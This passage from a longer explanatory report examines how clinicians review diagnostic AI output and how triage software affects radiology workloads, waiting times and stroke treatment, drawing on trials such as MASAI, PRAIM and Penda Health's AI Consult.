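Clinicians miss some errors in real care too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. That implies they rejected about three quarters of the errors, far more than the radiologists in the mammography experiment did, perhaps because a heart tracing is easier to check.

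The largest recent study of everyday use is *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system before and after the introduction of an FDA-cleared program. The program moves scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and highlights the suspicious region.

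Radiologists rejected about 30% of the program's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second. They might have learned that the program was usually right, or they might have started checking less carefully. The data fit both explanations. Rejection rates also varied widely among radiologists. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost no positive findings, while the most sceptical 5% rejected roughly half or more.

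When the program found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time. Because most scans show no clot, the other 3% account for a larger share of the clots diagnosed. Radiologists diagnosed a clot that the program had not flagged in 1.6% of all scans, while both found one in 8.9%. The program had therefore not flagged around 15% of the clots that radiologists diagnosed. If those diagnoses were right, a hospital that relied on the program alone would have missed them.

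However, the study had no independent check on whether the radiologist or the program was right. Some of these patients had another scan within 30 days, and in 54% of those cases neither the radiologist nor the program found a clot on the new scan. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. Specialists' notes looked much the same whether or not they had the chatbot's help, so they do not seem to have copied its assessments wholesale. The trial doesn't show what they would have done if an assessment had been wrong.

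### First-generation mammography software

Earlier software for reading mammograms, known as computer-aided detection, showed promise in tests but disappointed in use. After the FDA approved one such program, ImageChecker, in 1998, Medicare and many private insurers began paying for computer-aided detection, and within three years about 10% of US mammography facilities had adopted it.

Early tests found that the marks helped radiologists see more cancers. In 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reported on 19 radiologists who read 120 old mammograms, all originally passed as normal. In 31 of the women, cancer appeared before the next screening. Radiologists identified these cancers in 42.1% of readings with the software's marks, compared with 32.2% without. But they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women with the marks, up from 16.9% without.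 The software put at least one mark on 82% of the cancer-free cases, so radiologists had to dismiss false marks on most of the mammograms they read.

A team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, then looked at real screening at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of these had adopted the software, all using ImageChecker. After adoption, their recall rate rose from 101 to 132 per 1,000 mammograms, and their biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. The number of cancers detected barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but there were only 156 cancers in the period after adoption, so the rise could have been chance. Across all 43 facilities, overall accuracy was lower with the software than without it.

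Fenton's 2007 findings set off a dispute. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a rival study by Gromet's group, which found that the software made a single reader more sensitive with only a small increase in recalls. Gromet argued that the software offered a benefit comparable to double reading, which most US practices could not afford. Neither study randomly assigned mammograms to be read with or without the software, so differences between sites or periods could have affected both results. But Fenton's study shows that when nearly every patient is healthy, an evaluation that counts extra cancers found can miss the harm from false alarms.

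### When the two together do better

Modern software has done better in randomised trials. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers without the loss of specificity that followed ImageChecker's adoption. Software also helped in colonoscopy trials, where it marks possible adenomas (bowel growths that can turn into cancer) on the live video. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%.

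These trials show that clinicians with AI can outperform clinicians without it, but not that the clinicians improved on the AI, because no group of patients had the AI alone. For breast screening, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite Leibig and colleagues (2022), who found that combining the strengths of radiologists and AI gave better results than either alone. Vara's co-founder Bunk was one of Leibig's co-authors.

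Sánchez suggests that marks on an image might help more than a language model's diagnosis because a doctor can check a mark quickly by looking at the spot. Checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided, so a busy doctor either redoes the work or trusts the answer without checking it. This explanation fits the trial results, but nobody has tested it directly. Marks also don't help with findings that the software fails to mark.

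### Detection after the software is switched off

A reviewer can catch an AI's mistakes only with skills that do not depend on the AI, and regular use might erode those skills. Sánchez found only one study that measured this effect directly. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI into routine colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without it in the three months after.

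Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study was observational and did not assign patients at random, and Sánchez lists several other possible explanations for the fall. Patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after the change may have differed from those who had one before it. Detection can also vary with the season or drift over time. Even if the doctors did get worse, they may have lost concentration rather than ability, for example by getting used to waiting for the software's marks. Three months is also too short to tell whether any loss of skill lasts.

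A loss of 6 points would be smaller than the gains of 9 to 14 points in the randomised trials, so patients examined with the software could still benefit overall. The patients at risk would be those examined when it is unavailable and those whose adenomas it fails to mark.

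## Which design features make review more effective?

To make review more effective, a design must raise *c*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, by enough to outweigh any rise in *o*, the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. Some designs try to do this by giving the reviewer more information about each answer. Others change the order of the work or who does which part.

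### Confidence signals

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything closely, so a signal that marks doubtful answers could direct their attention to the ones that most need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The same Lahore group found in a 2025 trial that flawed ChatGPT advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points.

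The 72 participants were physicians with at least 10 hours of training in using language models, according to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder. Each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set expectations. The other was a rating of the recommendation for that case, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour and based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

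Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could therefore be slight or nearly as large as the loss in the 2025 trial. Because the treatment group saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped.

The benefit also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose the cues raised scores by 17.2 points when the advice was wrong but lowered them by 2 points when it was right, because some physicians came to distrust good advice. If half the advice were wrong, as in the trial, the average score would rise by 7.6 points, but if only 5% were wrong, it would fall by about 1 point.

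A traffic light can also be wrong, because language models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share a misconception, such as an outdated view of which drug to try first. If all three rating models share ChatGPT's error, they will rate the bad advice highly. Averaging their ratings doesn't help, because it cancels out only the errors that differ between models. The physician then sees a green light next to a wrong answer, which is probably worse than no light.

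Suppose a physician catches 40% of wrong recommendations without a signal, 70% with a red light and 10% with a green one. If the rating models share a fifth of ChatGPT's errors, the physician catches 58% overall. If they share half, the physician catches 40%, the same as without the signal, and if they share more than half, the physician catches fewer. In the trial, the researchers planted the errors, so the rating models were not especially likely to share them. Errors that ChatGPT makes on its own may be harder for other models to detect.

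### Explanations

Regulators, including the FDA, have encouraged makers to show clinicians the basis for an AI's output, partly in the hope that clinicians will spot faulty reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether they do, using cases of respiratory failure. According to OR Manager's *Study* (2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part, and half saw explanations with the AI's predictions. The explanations highlighted the parts of the image that the model had relied on.

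The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% when they saw a sound model's predictions with explanations. But their accuracy fell sharply when the predictions came from models that researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations showed that these models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

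In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), adding explanatory visualisations to an AI's recommendation did not change how often clinicians made the same treatment choice as the AI. Clinicians who saw the recommendation matched it about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had not seen it. Some relied on their own first assessment and ignored the AI, while others began to doubt their plan when the AI's recommendation differed from it.

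A language model can explain its answers in words, which may be easier to check than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

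| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group (95% confidence interval) | How often they followed a right diagnosis | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

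The ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the list were the most likely to follow a wrong first choice, even though the list looks like the most cautious format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. The table supports this only in part. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, though that comparison rests on only four to seven cases per format. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for that difference in accuracy still favoured the reasoning, but the reasoning brought no significant benefit on cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format.

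### Order of reading

A clinician who must record a judgement before seeing the AI's can't simply copy it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared this order with showing the AI's opinion first. The clinician and a customised GPT-4 each diagnosed the case, and the system then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Of the 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first reached 85% accuracy and those who gave their own first reached 82%, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources, according to a summary of the trial by Everett and colleagues. Both arrangements helped, and there was no sign that committing first is better.

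One reason may be that the AI was no longer independent when the clinician went first. It could see the clinician's answer, although the researchers had instructed it to reason for itself. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later check of 58 cases, in which all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's 48% of the time when the AI went second and 3% when it went first. If the AI is repeating the clinician's opinion, its agreement adds no evidence but may still make the clinician more confident. A developer could avoid this by withholding the clinician's answer until the AI has produced its own.

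Committing to a judgment first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect when doctors saw them afterwards.

Committing to a reading before seeing the AI's marks also takes longer. If an unaided reading takes 60 seconds and checking the marks takes another 20, each case takes 80 seconds, a third longer than working without AI. The Swedish MASAI trial limited the extra time by having radiologists take a second look, with the marks, at only about 30% of examinations. With the same illustrative timings, the average would be 66 seconds.

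### Software that checks the clinician

Another option is to have the clinician make the decisions and the software look for errors. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, does this with a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of Penda's patients. Whenever an officer moves on from a completed part of the patient's record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the tool sends the record to GPT-4o for review.

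A green tick means the review raised no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can still leave the decision unchanged. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half the officers at each clinic access to the tool. For the others it ran silently, which let the researchers see what alerts those officers would have received. 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

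| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

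Installing the tool was not enough. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been chance. Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, so officers with the tool were often not acting on its alerts. Penda then coached them, appointed a champion at each clinic and showed each officer how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement.

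The colours predicted diagnostic errors, but imperfectly. Physicians found an error in 46% of diagnoses whose final colour was red, 35% of those in yellow and 21% of those in green. The colours did not predict errors in the choice of tests.

It is less clear whether patients benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

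The trial added no incentives for officers to follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases, so it found fault with the responses more often than with the alerts.

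Checking can also take time. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. In the later trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

### Leaving the decision to a physician

An AI can also gather the information and leave the decision to a physician, who reviews the case later. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested such a system, Google's g-AMIE, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. It interviews the patient by text chat, and a second AI component checks each reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. The system then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician can read the full conversation, edit the note and message, and either approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

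The study used actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the interviews under the same rules as g-AMIE. The supervising physicians did not know who had done each interview. After their review, the leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of g-AMIE's cases, 53.3% of the early-career physicians' and 63.3% of the mixed group's. The human interviewers were unfamiliar with the rules, so their results probably understate what they can do in ordinary practice.

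Supervising g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than full consultations by text had taken in an earlier study. But independent raters judged that the supervisors' edits improved diagnostic quality in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The supervisors did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had made up, and they added urgent referrals and other safeguards. Their review could therefore still have been worthwhile, but the study gives little reason to rely on it to catch a wrong diagnosis.

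*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a related system with 100 real patients in Boston. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if it became unsafe, but never needed to. With only 100 conversations, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as about 3%. Before the appointment, the clinician seeing the patient that day, who was not always their regular one, received the transcript and the AI's list of possible diagnoses. Live supervision occupies a physician for the whole conversation, so it suits a safety study better than routine care.

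### What hospitals can do

The Lahore trials did not test the most obvious measure, training, because all the participants were already trained. Penda's results suggest that continued coaching with feedback on individual performance helps, although Penda never tested coaching separately from the other changes.

Tracking how often clinicians override the AI is easy, but the rate is hard to interpret. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors and overturns 2% of its right answers will override it in about 4.9% of cases. So will a reviewer who corrects only 20% of its errors and overturns 4.1% of its right answers. But the first reviewer's final error rate is 3.9%, and the second's is 7.9%. A sudden fall in overrides is a reason to investigate, but only an independent check of the cases can show whether the clinicians have become careless or the software has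 improved. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound before pressing officers to follow them.

A hospital could measure *c* directly with hidden test cases. It would insert past cases with known answers and wrong AI output into the normal worklist, and count how many its clinicians correct. To estimate a true rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points, it would need about 92 cases, so it could realistically assess a department but not each doctor every month. It would also have to keep the test cases out of real patients' records. None of these trials tested this method, so it is only a recommendation.

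A second review of a random sample can find errors that both the AI and the clinician missed. Penda has used such reviews, but nobody has compared clinics with and without them to see whether they reduce errors. Small samples can give false reassurance. Before introducing the current version of AI Consult, Penda audited 100 outputs of an earlier version and found none unsafe. If a problem affected 1% of outputs, an audit of that size would find no examples more than a third of the time.

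## Does the software save clinicians' time or shorten patients' waits?

Many of the designs that help a reviewer catch errors also take up the reviewer's time. Makers nevertheless promote diagnostic AI as a way to make clinics more efficient, a word that can refer to four different quantities:

- the number of readings, meaning how many times a clinician interprets an examination
- the minutes that each reading takes
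- the time a patient waits for a result or for treatment
- the cost, including the licence, the installation and any further tests that the software prompts

A hospital can reduce either the time clinicians spend or the time patients wait, and leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Triage software, for example, can shorten the wait for a patient with a stroke, but the radiologist still reads every scan and takes just as long over each one.

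### Fewer readings in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings.

That figure follows almost entirely from the rule that only examinations with the top score get a second reader. Standard double reading of 10,000 women takes 20,000 readings. If only one examination in ten gets a second reader, the same women need 11,000 readings, or 45% fewer. If a share *d* of examinations gets two readers, the saving is (1 − *d*)/2, so it would be 35% if three in ten had a second reader. The saving cannot exceed 50% if someone still reads every examination.

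This formula does not include the software's accuracy, so a programme that chose the tenth at random would also save 45% of readings. The researchers could calculate that saving without a trial, but they needed one to find out whether screening would still find as many cancers.

In the AI group, 29% more cancers were detected without an increase in false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity (80.5% against 73.8%) held across age groups and breast densities, and for invasive cancers but not in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

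The rate of interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, was 12% lower with AI support, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, just within the non-inferiority limit of 20% higher. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts descriptively, not as tests of a difference.

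Some of the gain in sensitivity may not have benefited patients. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening than the control group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, in which case the AI helped to find them earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those would have led only to unnecessary treatment. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, and it will take results from later screening rounds to tell them apart.

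A country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, cannot save readings as MASAI did because it has no second readings to drop. Screening 10,000 women there takes 10,000 readings, and following MASAI's rule would raise that to 11,000. The country might find more cancers by following the rule, but to reduce the work it would have to shorten each reading or leave some mammograms unread.

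Even in Sweden, the second look at high-scoring examinations probably made the percentage saving in hours smaller than the saving in readings. If a reading takes 60 seconds and the second look another 20, standard screening would take about 124 seconds of radiologists' time per woman and AI-supported screening about 77. That would save 38% of their time, compared with 44% of readings.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows a similar gap for Google's mammography software. The study used 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to simulate replacing the second of two human readers with the software. Reading time fell by 32%, although people did half as many initial readings. One likely reason is that a person still has to settle the cases on which the radiologist and the software disagree.

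### More cancers in Germany, but no fewer readings

PRAIM, the study of Vara's software in the German screening programme, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups, so using the software did not reduce the number of readings.

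The study also did not randomly assign women to the AI and control groups. An examination joined the AI group if at least one of its radiologists submitted the report from Vara's viewer. Because some radiologists switched to their usual viewer for suspicious cases, more of those cases ended up in the control group.

To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated each examination's chance of being in the AI group, based on who read it and whether the software had tagged it normal. They gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group, and little weight to those read by radiologists who almost always or almost never used Vara's viewer.

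| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the difference in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one, so the results depend heavily on whether the statistical model is right. There is some evidence that it is, because the researchers found a difference of only 0.8% (−9.9 to 11.6) when they ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect. But the model can correct only for the differences it includes. For example, it treats all examinations without a "normal" tag alike, although some look much more suspicious than others. If radiologists moved the most suspicious of these to their usual viewer,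 the study would understate the benefit of the AI.

It is also unclear how much the additional cancers matter. Of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become invasive. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 0.4 per 1,000, with a confidence interval that included zero. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have figures for interval cancers.

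### Minutes per reading

PRAIM reports median reading times of 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for those in the software's most suspicious group. The researchers could measure these times only in the AI group, and normal mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway, so the figures don't show how much time the tag saved, if any.

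The share of readings removed can overstate the time saved. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal, a use for which Vara has since obtained certification. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. But radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged examination and 67 on each of the others, so the tagged examinations, which made up 59% of the AI group's total, took only about 46% of its reading time. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases exactly as they did in the study, even though a much larger share of those cases would contain cancer.

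A direct comparison requires the same clinicians to read scans with and without the software. In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, 21 NHS clinicians assessed 20 scans from patients with suspected stroke, half of whom had a blockage in a large artery. They were faster and more accurate with the software. The result is encouraging, but clinicians in a quiet test session don't have to deal with interruptions, slow logins or the many scans that show nothing wrong.

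In ordinary care, software can also make the work longer, as Penda Health's AI checker did in one of its two studies in Nairobi.

### How triage changes a queue

How much waiting time triage software saves depends on how busy the department is. Thompson, Levine and colleagues, who all worked at the FDA at the time, calculated the effect using queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023).

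Suppose one radiologist reads 10 scans an hour, or one every six minutes on average, and eight scans an hour arrive at random. The radiologist is busy 80% of the time. Scans still have to queue, because several may arrive together and some take much longer than six minutes to read. The mean time from a scan's arrival to a completed reading is

60 / (10 − 8) = 30 minutes

Now suppose that 10% of patients have the disease, and that the hospital adds triage software whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Of the eight scans an hour, an average of 0.8 show the disease, and the software flags 0.72. It also flags 10% of the 7.2 healthy scans, which is another 0.72. In total it flags 1.44 scans an hour, and half of them are false alarms.

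When a flagged scan arrives, the radiologist interrupts any unflagged one and returns to it later. Flagged scans therefore compete only with each other, and their mean time to a completed reading is

60 / (10 − 1.44) = 7.0 minutes

Unflagged scans have to wait for the flagged ones as well as for each other:

60 × 10 / [(10 − 1.44) × (10 − 8)] = 35.0 minutes

The software flags the scans of nine in ten diseased patients, so their mean wait is 0.9 × 7.0 + 0.1 × 35.0 = 9.8 minutes, about 20 minutes shorter than without the software. But patients whose disease the software misses wait five minutes longer than they would without it.

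The table repeats the calculation for other arrival rates. All times are in minutes.

| Scans arriving per hour | Everyone, without software | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | Diseased patients, mean | Healthy patients, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 30.0 | 7.0 | 35.0 | 9.8 | 32.2 |
| 9 | 60.0 | 7.2 | 71.6 | 13.6 | 65.2 |

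With three arrivals an hour, the same software saves diseased patients only two minutes, because there is hardly any queue for them to skip. With nine, it saves them 46 minutes, and a maker could truthfully report either figure.

Triage software doesn't change the average wait across all patients at a given arrival rate, because the radiologist does the same work in a different order. Hiring a second radiologist would shorten the average wait, so the software is most useful to hospitals that can't hire one. At eight arrivals an hour, two radiologists without software would complete the average reading in about 7 minutes, for both healthy and diseased patients.

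The calculation also assumes that radiologists respond to a flag immediately. If they first finish the scan they are reading, the mean for diseased patients at eight arrivals an hour is about 14 minutes instead of 10.

The time saved also depends on the software's threshold. Flagging every case or none leaves the order of the queue unchanged, so the saving is greatest somewhere in between. In the example that Thompson and colleagues plot, with readings of 10 minutes, a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and a sensitivity of 95%, diseased patients wait about 36 minutes less. One passage in the paper gives the saving as about an hour, but the formulas support the lower figure.

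### Who waits longer

Most triage products detect a single disease. If a patient has a different urgent condition, the software will usually leave the scan unflagged, and other scans will move ahead of it. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended the queueing model to cover this case in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. They also work at the FDA, which had cleared more than 87 triage devices by then.

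In one simulation, a radiologist reads brain scans from patients with an LVO (a blocked large artery), patients with a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and its outer covering) and healthy people. The software checks only for LVO. Each reading takes 30 minutes on average, and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. At the threshold that saves LVO patients the most time, patients with a haemorrhage wait up to about 15 minutes longer than they would without the software. If the threshold is lower, false alarms fill the front of the queue and the delay grows to around 50 minutes.

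In the model, the average LVO patient always gained more time than the average haemorrhage patient lost. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a minute's delay does in each condition, which the model doesn't include.

A hospital that bought a second program to flag haemorrhages would have to decide how to rank the two kinds of alert. Mastrianni and colleagues found that putting LVO alerts first generally saved LVO patients more time than treating all alerts equally, but made other patients wait longer. Their simulator is listed in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, and a maker or hospital could use it to estimate these delays in advance.

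### The queueing model in a real hospital

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) tested the original model at an academic medical centre, using 11,252 chest scans from patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs. It compared reporting times before and after the hospital introduced BriefCase, an Aidoc triage program whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 90%, as in the example above.

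| Scans that showed a clot | Mean time to report, before | Mean time to report, after | Saving (95% confidence interval) | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

A new scan of some kind arrived every 2.2 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. As the model predicts, this modest difference was enough to produce a clear saving in one period and almost none in the other.

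The agreement is less impressive than it looks, though. The records did not show how many radiologists were available, so the researchers assumed three. The department typically had three or four, and with four the model would have predicted almost no saving in working hours. The researchers also discarded 5,327 of 16,579 scans, nearly a third, because the recorded scan time was later than the report time. And because the study was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the hospital could explain some of the difference.

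The model may still explain why earlier studies of similar software disagree. In the studies that Thompson and Fergus's team reviewed, the mean time saved for suspected clots ranged from 7 minutes (not statistically significant) to 12 minutes (significant). For clots found on scans done for other reasons, one hospital's median reporting time fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, while another hospital found no significant change. Scans that nobody considers urgent can sit in a queue for days, so an alert can save far more time on them.

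*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found a similar pattern for bleeding in the brain. Among outpatients, the median delay before someone opened the scan was 35 minutes if the software had flagged it and 326 minutes if not. Among emergency patients, whose scans radiologists already opened quickly, the medians were 14 and 16 minutes.

Comparing flagged with unflagged scans exaggerates the benefit, because the software also delays unflagged scans. In the worked example with eight arrivals an hour, flagged scans are finished 28 minutes sooner than unflagged ones, but only 23 minutes sooner than they would have been without the software.

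### Trials in stroke care

A faster alert helps a stroke patient only if treatment starts sooner. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues tested whether alerts from Viz.ai's LVO software led to earlier treatment at four Houston-area hospitals. All four began without alerts and then switched them on one at a time, in random order, except that the academic hospital went last. This made it easier to distinguish the software's effect from the gradual improvement the hospitals were already making.

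The study included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, in which a doctor removes the clot through a tube. After adjustment, the time from hospital arrival to the start of the procedure was 11.2 minutes shorter with the software. Neither the time to treatment with a clot-dissolving drug nor the length of the hospital stay changed significantly.

It is harder to tell whether patients recovered better. According to the abstract of *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, the odds ratio for functional independence was 1.3, with a confidence interval of 0.42 to 4.0, compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients to 13 of 103, but 11 minutes seems unlikely to account for all of that drop, and the patients treated after the switch had slightly better brain scans on arrival.

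Staff also received a phone app that let them view the images and message the whole team, so the trial can't show how much of the 11 minutes came from the AI. Because the trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, it did not measure how much time staff lost to false alerts or what happened to patients whose blockage went unrecognised.

Other stroke studies have found effects of different sizes. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* covers 970 thrombectomy patients at a Swedish university hospital that introduced software from the British company Brainomix. The adjusted median time from the first CT scan to the start of the procedure fell from 47 minutes to 35. This was a before-and-after study with no control group, so other improvements may have contributed.

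*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence* (2025) evaluated the software in a network where specialists advise other hospitals remotely. The time to thrombectomy hardly changed, from 156 minutes to 157. The time to clot-dissolving treatment fell from 47 minutes to 41, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Staff were still satisfied with the software, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that patients get treated sooner.

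### Faster X-ray reports, but no faster diagnosis

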